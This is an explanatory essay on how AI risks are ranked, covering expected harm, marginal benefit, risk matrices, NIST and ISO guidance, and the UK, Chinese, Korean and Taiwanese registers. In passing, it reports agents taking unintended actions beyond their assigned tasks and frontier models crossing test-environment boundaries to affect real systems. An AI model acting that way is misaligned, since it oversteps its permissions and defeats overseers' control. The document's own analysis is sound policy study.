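# How governments and AI developers prioritise among AI risks

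## What it means to rank risks, openly or in effect

Governments and AI developers publish long lists of the ways artificial intelligence could do harm, from biased hiring software and fraud to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Ranking these risks means ordering them by a stated measure, so that readers can tell which risks should get attention before others. Many lists are unranked, meaning they give no order, score or weight.

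Grouping risks does not rank them. The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 nations and international organisations support, sorts its risks into three categories, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Such categories show that fraud is a kind of misuse, but not whether it matters more than, say, a faulty medical model. The order matters because there are not enough resources to deal with every listed risk. For example, a testing team that spends March on cyberattacks cannot test for other risks that month.

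### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A model that can write working malware is a hazard even if nobody has misused it yet. The nearest term in *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), the general guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, is "risk source". Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens within a given period. In the ISO guidelines, it can be a measured frequency, a calculated probability or a judgement in words. Severity is how large the harm would be if it happened, measured in deaths, money or another suitable unit.

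Expected harm joins the two:

expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

If a risk could turn out in several ways, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and adds the results. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The accompanying Playbook, in the copy hosted by myctrl.tools, shortens this to "risk ≈ impact x likelihood", though it also allows other ways of combining the two.

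How risks rank can depend heavily on the measure used, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government has to weigh fraud with cloned voices against an AI-assisted attack on the power grid.

| | Voice-cloning fraud | Attack on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Probability this year | 90% | 1% |
| Size of the harm | $100 million | $20 billion |
| Expected harm | $90 million | $200 million |
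| Share of expected harm that the next $1 million removes | 10% | 1% |
| Harm avoided by that $1 million | $9 million | $2 million |

By likelihood, fraud comes first. By severity the grid attack does, and it stays first by expected harm, at a little over twice the figure for fraud. Yet the next million dollars does more good against fraud. The last row gives the marginal benefit, the harm avoided by the next unit of effort, and it can reverse an order that expected harm has set. A ranking by expected harm is therefore not yet a spending plan. (The million would have to remove more than 4.5% of the grid risk before the grid became the better buy.)

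The ranking by expected harm is also fragile. It reverses if the true probability of the grid attack is below 0.45%, and it is hard to see how anyone could confidently tell 0.3% from 1% for an event that has never happened. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify and that this is a problem when the consequences are severe. The International AI Safety Report found that systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are remain limited for the vast majority of AI risks, as Computer Weekly reported. NIST warns that a failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either low or high.

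The table is also misleading because it puts both harms in dollars, when deaths, lost privacy and unfair refusals of credit have no natural common unit. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide on the risks of information and communications technology that tries to put unlike risks on a common scale. It expresses them in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can allocate resources across them. This is workable inside a company, but it mainly counts the organisation's own losses and may give very little weight to harm to strangers. The definition of risk in ISO's guidelines, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", has the same limitation. A bank and a civil-rights agency have different objectives, so they could agree on every probability and still rank the same risks in opposite orders.

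### Five ways to order risks

People who write laws, strategies and company policies can order risks in at least five ways, and only one of them involves saying so.

1. A stated ranking says which risks come first. NIST, for instance, holds that safety risks with the potential for serious injury or death "call for the most urgent prioritization".
2. Tiers sort systems or uses into classes with different duties, as the European Union's AI Act does when it bans some uses outright and puts heavy duties on others that it calls high-risk.
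3. A scope admits some risks and omits others, as when OpenAI tests and safeguards its models in a short list of Tracked Categories, such as cybersecurity.
4. A threshold triggers action once a risk or a capability reaches a certain level; NIST advises organisations to halt development and deployment safely where, among other triggers, catastrophic risks are present.
5. Duties, work or money arrive in some order, as in NIST's plan to update its guidance on responding to incidents, where the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and only "a possible Part B" on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

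An implicit ranking is an order of risks that a document's writers create without stating it, through what they include, define, delay or fund. Tiers, scope, thresholds and timing all rank risks in this way. Lawmakers who ban one practice and only require a label on another have treated the banned practice as worse, whether or not they ever compared the two. Because the basis for the ranking is unstated, readers have to guess whether likelihood, severity, political pressure or ease of enforcement explains why one risk got higher priority than another, and the writers never have to defend the comparison.

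Implicit rankings are also coarser than stated ones. Tiers do not order the uses within a tier, and a scope only separates what is covered from what is not. Thresholds order levels of a single risk, but they are little help in comparing two different risks unless someone has set both thresholds at the same expected harm. A developer that must add safeguards when a model reaches some level of cyber capability, and again at some level of biological capability, does not necessarily regard the two levels as equally dangerous.

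Scope deserves particular suspicion because organisations set it before they identify or analyse any risk. In the process that ISO recommends, an organisation settles its "specific inclusions and exclusions" while planning the work. A danger outside the scope never gets a likelihood or a severity, so it ends up at the bottom of the order without anyone having assessed it. Excluding it may be entirely reasonable, since another team may be responsible for it, but the exclusion doesn't show that the danger is small.

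An implicit ranking is good evidence of which risks will receive effort, but much weaker evidence of which risks its writers think most dangerous. For example, a reader could conclude from the order of the two parts of NIST's incident plan, both still only under consideration, that the agency regards cyberattacks as the greater danger. It seems at least as likely that the plan starts with cybersecurity because the publication under revision is an established guide to cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk reported that the plan also includes a separate document on highly capable agents that take unintended actions outside their assigned task during training and evaluation, so NIST does not seem indifferent to malfunction. Habit, legal powers and existing expertise can produce the same ranking as a deliberate priority.

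### What NIST and ISO advise when resources are finite

The NIST framework and ISO 31000 are general-purpose guides to managing risk in an organisation. Both assume that no organisation can treat every risk.

NIST argues that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway, and that unrealistic expectations can waste scarce resources. It says organisations should accept that "not all AI risks are the same" and give the most urgent attention to the risks they judge highest for a particular system in a particular setting, such as one hospital's diagnostic tool. NIST does not ask anyone to compare risks across a whole society, such as biological weapons and job losses, and its framework contains no national ranking.

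Under the framework, a risk's priority for treatment depends on "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". Including methods allows an organisation to put a smaller risk ahead of a larger one because it knows how to reduce the smaller one, which is close to the reasoning in the last row of the table above. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this stage, has "or" where the framework has "and". Read literally, this would let a company set priorities by its resources alone, but the difference is probably a drafting error.

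NIST's framework gives organisations a procedure for ranking risks but leaves the ranking to them. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. Where no law or sector rule sets a limit, NIST tells each organisation to define a reasonable tolerance for itself, so two companies could follow the procedure faithfully and rank the same risks in opposite orders.

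NIST's guidance does favour some priorities over others. Besides the line on serious injury and death, NIST suggests that higher initial priority may suit systems trained on personal data or whose outputs affect people, and lower priority may suit systems that interact only with other machines. In the Playbook, it advises organisations to prioritise risks to physical safety, legal liabilities, regulatory compliance and negative impacts on individuals, groups or society. That list seems to cover almost every risk, and it does not rank physical injury against a company's exposure to lawsuits.

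NIST advises organisations to begin measurement with the most significant risks, but they have to know which risks are significant before they have measured them. The framework therefore has an earlier stage of rough estimates, based on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Such estimates should be enough for a familiar product. For a capability that no earlier model had, these records will be thin, and the starting order will be mostly judgement. NIST also gives the useful advice to document the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure. This takes little effort and lets outsiders see and dispute omissions.

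Under ISO's guidelines, an organisation instead sets criteria for how much risk it may take, analyses each risk, and compares the results with the criteria. It need not compare the risks with one another, and could complete this step with only a list of the risks that exceed the criteria. The treatment plan, which comes later, should identify the order in which the organisation will carry out its treatments. The organisation chooses treatments by weighing their benefits against cost and effort, within its available resources.

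ISO 31000 calls for ranking actions, and only indirectly for ranking risks. The two rankings can differ because one action may reduce several risks at once. Better protection against model theft, for example, reduces the risk of every misuse a thief might have intended, so it could belong at the top of a plan even if none of those misuses would top a list of risks. Other standards call for ranking risks more directly. ISO/IEC 27005, on information security, has a clause titled "Prioritizing the analysed risks for risk treatment".

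The NIST framework is voluntary, and ISO describes its own guide as guidance that organisations cannot use for certification. NIST is updating the framework and will then update the Playbook, while the third edition of ISO's *Risk management* has reached the committee draft stage. Neither guide offers much evidence about results. NIST writes that risks deemed more serious receive more oversight and resources, but it gives no figures, and in 2023 it left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work.

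### Who has to choose, and what they have to allocate

Three kinds of actor have to choose among AI risks, and each controls different things. Governments, meaning ministers and legislatures, decide how to spend public money, which legal duties to impose, and how to use the limited time a parliament has to pass laws. If they rank risks, the ranking should be visible in their strategies, statutes and budgets.

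Standards bodies such as NIST, regulators, and the public institutes that test AI models all work within the mandates that governments give them. They mostly allocate the time of specialist staff, deciding which models to test and for what, which guidance to write, and which complaints to investigate. Under its incident plan, NIST intends to examine log-keeping, information-sharing and the tracing of system behaviour, and to convene a task group and a wider community of practitioners, as MeriTalk reported. This is in addition to the revised guide and the document on agents, and most of the work is likely to compete for the same small pool of experts.

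Developers, the companies that build the models, allocate computing power and the time of researchers and engineers. They also decide when to delay a model for more testing, which means giving up revenue and perhaps a lead over a rival. Their published safety frameworks show which severe risks they have promised to test for. They disclose far less about their internal spending, so outsiders may know very little about how they allocate these resources.

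Three questions apply to all of these actors. The first is whether they rank AI risks, either explicitly or through tiers, scope, thresholds and timing. The second is whether a ranking changes how they allocate money, staff or computing power, or whether habit and events determine that regardless. The third is whether leaving a list unranked is a fault, which depends partly on what the list is for. A checklist meant to keep dangers from being overlooked doesn't need an order, but someone with a fixed budget and forty entries does, and will have to supply one if the list's writers did not.

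## The arguments for and against ranking

People who want AI risks ranked argue first that resources are scarce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a team led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, says public attention is scarce too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, argues that effective risk management requires prioritisation and that few people have attempted it systematically for AI.

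Opponents of ranking mostly accept that resources are limited, but they doubt that anyone knows enough to rank the risks, or that publishing a ranking would do more good than harm.

### What goes wrong without a ranking

An unranked list hides trade-offs. If a ministry lists twelve risks but has staff for only four, an official must decide which eight will wait. The official probably won't record why, so people exposed to those eight risks cannot challenge the reasoning. The usual reply is that whoever wrote the list had no authority to choose. That is fair from a scientific panel or a standards agency, whose job is to describe risks so that governments can decide, but much less convincing from a ministry, which controls the budget.

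Critics also complain that institutions can pick the easy items on a list. A company that works on four of the twelve risks can truthfully claim to be acting on the list, whichever four it picked. A company left to choose will tend to prefer risks that could cost it money. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, the psychological and social harms of non-consensual intimate imagery fall on its victims, not on the maker of the image generator.

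Choosing easy items can be reasonable, because effort on them may have a high marginal benefit. The objection to choosing them is stronger when the work is easy for some other reason. For example, publishing a policy on discrimination is easier than making a hiring system less discriminatory, but either lets a company tick off the same item.

The last complaint is that nobody can check an unranked list against spending. If a strategy mentions fraud, biological weapons and job losses without ordering them, any budget is consistent with it. With a ranking, an auditor could at least ask why the risk in ninth place receives half the money. The US Environmental Protection Agency once made this kind of comparison possible by ranking environmental problems. But whether a mismatch is a mistake depends on what the money can achieve.

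### Ten units of effort and three risks

Suppose an agency has ten specialists for a year and faces three risks, with expected harms of 100 for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. Nobody knows how to do much about A, so each specialist working on it would reduce its expected harm by only 1. Each of the first five specialists on B would reduce its expected harm by 6, and each of the first two on C would reduce its expected harm by 4. Adding more specialists to B or C would have no further effect.

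The table gives the harm avoided under four plans. The last column shows the results if someone found a better method against A, so that each unit there avoided 10, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Plan | Units on A, B, C | Harm avoided if a unit on A avoids 1 | Harm avoided if a unit on A avoids 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the largest risk | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 100 |
| In proportion to size | 6.7, 2.7, 0.7 | 25 | 85 |
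| Equal shares | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 31 | 61 |
| Five on B, two on C, the rest on A | 3, 5, 2 | 41 | 68 |

When a unit spent on A avoids 1, the agency does worst by spending everything on the largest risk. It does best by funding B up to its limit (5 × 6 = 30), then C (2 × 4 = 8), and spending the remaining three units on A (3 × 1 = 3). The right order for spending is therefore B, C, A, although the order by size is A, B, C. Splitting the budget equally also does better than splitting it in proportion to size, even though it wastes more than one unit on C.

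This does little to support unranked lists. Once each unit of effort on A avoids 10, the agency can avoid all 100 of A's expected harm by putting all ten units there, while equal shares would avoid 39 less. The expected harms, and therefore the ranking by size, are the same in both columns. Only the effect of a unit of effort on A has changed, yet the best allocation to A has risen from three units to ten. A ranking by size may match a ranking by marginal benefit, but nobody can tell from the sizes alone whether it does.

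Saeri and colleagues read ISO 31000 as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That is the plan in the second row of the table, and it is not the best plan in either column. ISO's advice to weigh benefits against cost and effort is closer to the reasoning behind the fourth row. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their own prioritisation rests on perceived danger and leaves "untouched" the tractability of each risk, meaning how far effort can reduce it.

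Spending in proportion to size does limit the potential shortfall when the agency doesn't know which column it is in. The proportional plan falls short of the best result by about 16 in one case and 15 in the other, while each of the other three plans falls short by more than 30 in one of the two cases. The numbers are invented, so this doesn't prove anything general, but it suggests that size is a tolerable guide when nobody knows what works and a poor one once people do.

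The agency also needs less precision than the table implies. Risk A should rank above C if a unit of effort on it avoids more than 4, and above B if it avoids more than 6. An agency that could only estimate the figure for A as between 1 and 3 would still know to rank it last. The auditor needs to know both the expected harm from each risk and the harm that another unit of effort would avoid. Without the second figure, the auditor can't tell whether low spending on A is neglect or good sense.

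### The case for leaving lists unranked

Defenders of unranked lists mainly argue that the probabilities are poorly known. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that scientists do not always agree on how likely or severe the risks are, which makes it difficult for policymakers to know "whether and how they should be prioritised". The disagreement is especially wide for the most extreme risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, who thinks it is effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says there is no standard method for calculating such a figure. Each estimate is one person's judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control, and how well governments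 will respond.

Everyday harms leave records, but these can also mislead. The World Internet Conference's report cites the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which draws on media coverage and recorded about 2,700 cases for 2024 and 4,600 for 2025. The report warns that press coverage and changes in collection methods affect these totals, and that more records do not necessarily mean more harm. A ranking based on them would favour harms that journalists notice, so a deepfake of a politician would probably count for more than thousands of little-noticed errors in decisions about welfare payments.

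The best reply is that people who have to choose cannot avoid estimating. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. Risk managers commonly work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a figure communicates more than "significant risk" and makes disagreement more productive, and it puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. It also acknowledges that splitting an argument into many steps and multiplying the probabilities may introduce bias, while using only a few steps may hide how many things must all be true.

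These replies work better for private decisions than for published rankings. A minister has to act on some estimate, but a range from zero to 99% would justify placing existential catastrophe almost anywhere on a list. Very large harms create a further problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a claimed disaster is big enough, its expected harm will exceed that of everything else on the list however small its probability, so anyone could push a favourite risk to the top by claiming it would do more harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses this objection for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That should satisfy people who accept those probabilities, but it won't persuade LeCun. A more modest solution is to publish a range for each risk and treat risks as tied where their ranges overlap, which would still rank some pairs.

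Another defence of not ranking is that the harms differ in kind. The entries on a list can differ in kind too, because writers use "risk" for both the cause of an unwanted event and its probability, as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) observes. For example, "insufficient testing" is a cause, and a wrong diagnosis is one possible result. Ranking the two against each other counts some of the same harm twice. Outcomes are also hard to compare with one another. Saeri and colleagues used one severity scale for deaths, financial losses and lost freedoms, but they concede that its steps may not be equivalent across these harms.

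Governments already compare unlike harms when they set budgets. A government that funds three specialists on biological weapons and one on discrimination has decided how much weight to give each, and publishing a ranking would at least make that decision visible. A partial ranking would avoid some of the difficulty of comparing unlike harms. Experts could rank risks to life and risks to privacy separately, and leave elected politicians to weigh life against privacy.

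Risks also cause one another. The World Internet Conference's report sorts AI risks into five areas and stresses that they are not independent, since a single incident often involves several. These links can change a ranking. In the first version of the ten-unit example, B comes before C because a unit avoids 6 points of harm on B and 4 on C. If each point of harm from C also causes two points of harm in B, a unit on C avoids 12 in all, and C ranks first even though its own expected harm is still the smallest of the three.

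This is an objection to careless ranking, and crediting each action with all the harm it prevents would answer it. Doing that requires a model of which risks cause which, and no such model exists for most AI risks. But an unranked list contains no information about causes either, so someone who divides effort equally among its entries will miss the importance of C, just as someone who ranks by size will.

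A low rank could also become an excuse for neglect. A finance ministry looking for savings could use an official ranking to justify cutting work on the risks at the bottom. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to treat the low ratings for harm to AI systems themselves as a judgement that this risk is unimportant, because their severity scale did not cover it, but few people who see only the ranking will know about the warning. Ranks can also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear path to regaining it. Within the year, the World Internet Conference's report cited documented cases in which frontier models had crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. Those cases fell short of a full loss of control, but they are a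 reason to revisit a low rank.

Neglect is just as possible with an unranked list, and harder to notice. Setting a minimum amount of effort for every risk, and a rule for when to reassess it, protects against neglect better than leaving the risks unranked. The World Internet Conference's report proposes something similar for its least pressing situations, which would receive routine management and periodic review, and be reassessed if use expands substantially, the system enters high-impact settings, or similar incidents start to cluster. A low rank by size also does not justify zero effort. In the first version of the example, C is the smallest risk but deserves two units of effort before A gets any.

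The strongest argument for leaving a list of risks unranked seems to be that it helps people check whether they have missed any. Bengio and colleagues describe taxonomies, which sort risks into categories with examples, as a starting point for identifying the risks of a particular application. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool could go through such a list and discover that it had forgotten about privacy. If the list were ranked, its staff might stop after the fifth entry. However, this only shows that people should list risks before they rank them. Bengio and colleagues also describe risk registers, which are common in cybersecurity and other industries. A register records each risk with its priority, its owner and a plan for reducing it, so it can rank risks without leaving any out.

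### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Organisations that lack numerical estimates but still want to rank risks often use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a label such as low, medium or high. Bengio and colleagues list matrices among the tools for analysing AI risk and report that some developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks. A matrix seems a sensible compromise between false precision and no ranking at all.

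*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, which was Cox's central criticism. Matrices were already popular in fields from terrorism to highway construction, and national and international standards had encouraged their use, but Cox found little research that rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

It is easy to construct a case. Measure likelihood and loss on scales from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. A risk is low if it falls in the lower half of both scales, high if it falls in the upper half of both, and medium otherwise. Now take two risks:

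- The first has a probability of 0.45 and a loss of 0.45. Both are under 0.5, so the matrix rates it low. Its expected loss is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20.
- The second has a probability of 0.51 and a loss of 0.1. Its probability is just over the line, so the matrix rates it medium. Its expected loss is 0.51 × 0.1, or about 0.05.

The risk with the lower rating has about four times the expected loss. The reversal happens because the label records only which cell a risk is in, not where it sits in that cell. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof in plain terms, notes that such errors are possible whenever one risk is rated medium and the other is not, because some points in the higher-rated cell always have a smaller expected loss than some points in the lower-rated one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks one of Cox's examples of a reversal, involving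 two hazards of environmental damage.

If one risk falls at a random point in the low cell and another at a random point in a medium cell, the grid above puts them in the wrong order about 17% of the time. That might be acceptable for a first sorting. But Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the common risks are mild and the severe ones rare. For example, if the probability and loss of every risk on a list add up to 0.75, every risk that the matrix rates low has an expected loss above 0.125, and every risk that it rates medium has one below 0.125. Every comparison between the two groups is then wrong, whereas ordering them at random would get about half right.

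Lists of AI risks probably have something like this pattern. Scams are frequent and individually small, while an attack with an engineered virus would be rare and enormous. Cox's criticism should therefore count for more for AI risks than for risks of roughly similar severity.

A matrix can still reliably separate the worst risks from the trivial ones. In the grid above, a risk rated high always has a larger expected loss than one rated low. A finer grid would also make the errors smaller. But no grid of likelihood and severity can show how to divide a budget, because it doesn't measure what effort on each risk would achieve. Cox also argued that people cannot allocate resources effectively from a matrix's categories alone.

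The World Internet Conference's team uses a grid with different axes. It classifies situations by urgency and potential consequences, and each cell prescribes a kind of response:

| | Localised or reversible consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Rapid response to contain the harm | Testing before deployment, with means of intervening afterwards |
| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

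This avoids much of Cox's criticism, because the cells describe different jobs and do not have to be ranked. A voice-cloning scam needs a fast takedown and a slow change in the job market needs monitoring, whichever is worse. But an agency still has to decide how many people to put on each job. The team also sets no numerical limits for urgency or consequences, so two ministries could follow the method correctly and still place the same situation in different cells.

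### Two unranked lists

The *Generative AI Profile* (2024) is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It applies the institute's general *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* to systems that generate text, images and other content. It defines twelve risks that these systems create or make worse, including easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, confidently stated falsehoods, loss of privacy, environmental damage, harmful bias and weaker information security.

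NIST numbers its twelve risks in alphabetical order, from "CBRN Information or Capabilities" to "Value Chain and Component Integration", but doesn't say so where it introduces the list. A hurried reader could easily mistake number 1 for the top priority, especially since it concerns weapons of mass destruction.

NIST does not say why it left the risks unranked, but it gives several reasons why ranking them would be difficult. Some risks are unknown, and others are hard to estimate because the systems have so many uses and users. Developers disclose little about their training data, and the science of measuring AI is immature. In its entries on individual risks, NIST writes that the overall impact of confident falsehoods is difficult to estimate and that there is no agreed method for estimating environmental impacts. The risks also overlap. NIST notes that excessive deference to automated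 systems can worsen the effects of both falsehoods and bias, and one possible grouping it gives places data privacy in all three categories. Some of its risk labels refer to an outcome, some to the thing at risk, and others to a source.

The agency leaves the ranking to its readers, as it does in its general framework, saying that they "may" wish to allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of negative impacts. This is defensible because different organisations, such as a hospital and a film studio, would face the twelve risks in very different proportions. That reason applies less to government departments, which serve the same population and draw on the same public budget.

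Even so, the document contains implicit rankings. The working group that informed it concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before deployment, and disclosing incidents. NIST says that its suggested actions primarily address those four areas. The amount of advice on each risk may therefore reflect how well one of these approaches suits it, and an organisation that worked through every action could be following the working group's agenda more than responding to the size of its own risks.

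NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, because it wanted to focus on risks with an existing evidence base. It applied this rule loosely to CBRN weapons. Its entry on them is largely about what AI may do "in the future", and it cites research which found that language models gave minimal help in planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine provides. Including the risk looks wise in retrospect. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Ranking risks by likelihood alone, on the evidence of 2024, might well have put this one near the bottom.

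The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 synthesises research for policymakers, with guidance from more than 100 experts, and covers eight risks under the headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, governments started the series because a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". This reasoning supports ranking the risks, or at least estimating their severity and likelihood so that others could rank them.

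The report describes the evidence risk by risk, without ranking the risks or giving a common set of estimates. It names how to prioritise among diverse risks as a key challenge for policymakers, much as the first edition did a year earlier. Systematic data on most of the harms are scarce, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers, deployers and infrastructure providers share too little information for anyone to easily determine which risks are most likely or would do the most damage.

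The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its stated reason is that it aims to summarise scientific evidence, and neither the report nor its panel of government nominees endorses any particular policy. It gives no separate reason for not ranking the risks. The rule against recommendations doesn't fully explain the omission, since judging one risk more likely or more severe than another is a scientific matter and does not tell a government what to do. The main reason is probably missing data. Reviewers nominated by so many governments and organisations may also have found it hard to agree on an order. Whatever the reason, institutions cannot act in proportion to the likelihood and severity of each risk without estimates of them. The report does give them an idea of how strong the evidence is for each risk, but strong evidence for a risk does not mean that the risk is large.

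The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They made the change after consultation, and they argue that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, are already considering the broader effects of AI. Neither reason implies that bias or loss of privacy does less harm than the risks the report still covers.

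NIST excluded speculative risks because the evidence for them was thin, and kept bias, privacy, environmental damage and intellectual property. Bengio and colleagues did almost the opposite, concentrating on the risks that scientists understand least and dropping those four subjects. An organisation that checked its own list against only one of these documents could miss loss of control, which has no entry in NIST's list, or bias and privacy, which have no section in the 2026 report.

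## What national strategies and risk registers say

Governments' strategies and risk registers should show how ministers choose among risks. Readers can check which risks each document names, whether it ranks them, what reason it gives, and which risks have an action with a date and someone responsible for carrying it out.

The documents differ in kind. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends actions to federal agencies. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers national emergencies from floods to terrorism. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 catalogues AI risks and countermeasures, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* summarises it for European readers. South Korea has a basic law on AI, which *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, on the news site OhmyNews, compares with the Chinese and American approaches. Taiwan also has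 a basic law on AI, under which its Ministry of Digital Affairs published *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), a framework for classifying AI risks.

| Document | Risks named | Order stated | Reason given | Action, owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, passages on free speech and the courts | Ideological slant, deepfakes, fabricated evidence | None | Free speech and truthful AI in government | Revise NIST's framework; Commerce Department; no date |
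| UK National Risk Register | 95 entries, with AI as an influence on them | Scores for likelihood and impact, but none for AI | Emergency planning concerns sudden events | Officials own each risk; the published actions are undated examples |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Nearly thirty | None among the risks; five levels for grading | Intelligence, use and scale of the system | Countermeasures for the risks; work on a grading standard began ten days later |
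| Korea's AI Basic Act | Ten high-impact areas of use | High-impact areas above other uses | Where people use AI | Revise the guidelines on high-impact AI; science ministry; January 2027 |
| Taiwan's framework | A table of risk types | Left to each ministry | The basic law gives ministries the task | Each ministry writes rules for its own sector |

### How the UK scores emergencies

Of these governments, the UK's comes closest to an explicit ranking. Its register is the public version of a confidential assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to its companion booklet, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each entry, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Panels from industry, charities, universities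 and local bodies then challenge the assessments.

Officials score the likelihood of each scenario from 1 to 5:

| Score | Chance that the scenario happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The top band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the assessment is relatively unlikely, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explained for an earlier edition.

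Impact also runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a risk that is catastrophic in one respect would apparently score as high as one that is catastrophic in all seven.

The result is a risk matrix, and Cox's criticism applies to it, though the likelihood bands are well chosen for rare events. Each boundary is five times the one below, so the bands separate rare risks from very rare ones. Weighing likelihood against impact is harder. For example, if a catastrophic risk scores 2 for likelihood and a "significant" one (impact 4) scores 4, the significant event is roughly 25 times as likely. The catastrophe then has the larger expected harm only if it would be more than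 about 25 times as bad, and readers can't tell whether it would be from the names of the impact levels.

Officials also estimate the likelihood of malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over two years and that of all other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. This is sensible for planning, but it makes attacks look less likely relative to accidents and natural hazards. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be nearly 10%, which would score 4. Many of the sudden harms that people fear from AI are attacks, so this probably affects AI-related risks more than most.

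Still, the scores let readers dispute specific judgements, which an unranked list does not. In 2026, for example, officials raised the impact of a water supply failure to catastrophic and explained that further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. The scores are not a spending plan, however. The *Guide* suggests that companies audit their backup generators and that charities help with vaccinations, but only as examples of possible actions, and it sets no deadlines.

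### Why AI has no score in the UK register

The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are sudden, time-limited events that require an emergency response. Chronic risks erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The register's matrix includes only acute risks.

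The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which uses its own method and groups 26 risks into seven themes. AI has a single entry of about four pages, on the impacts of its "use and capability". Neighbouring entries cover cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, explained this division in *Climate Change*, a written answer about climate tipping points. He wrote that the register focuses on discrete events that are likely to occur over the next two to five years (Jarvis, 2025). Officials consider long-term trends for their effect on those events. At every update, the *Guide* requires the officials responsible for a risk to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, worsen it.

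AI can therefore raise the scores of other risks, but the bands are wide enough to hide much of the effect. If AI raised the chance of each of ten kinds of attack from 6% to 9%, the expected number of attacks would rise by half, but each kind would still score 4 and the matrix would not change. An entry for AI would at least give officials somewhere to record the combined change.

The 2026 register adds seven risks: a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a wider digital failure, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. Defence Online (2026) reported that the update reflected AI's role in making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. AI could contribute to most of the seven, but none is about AI itself.

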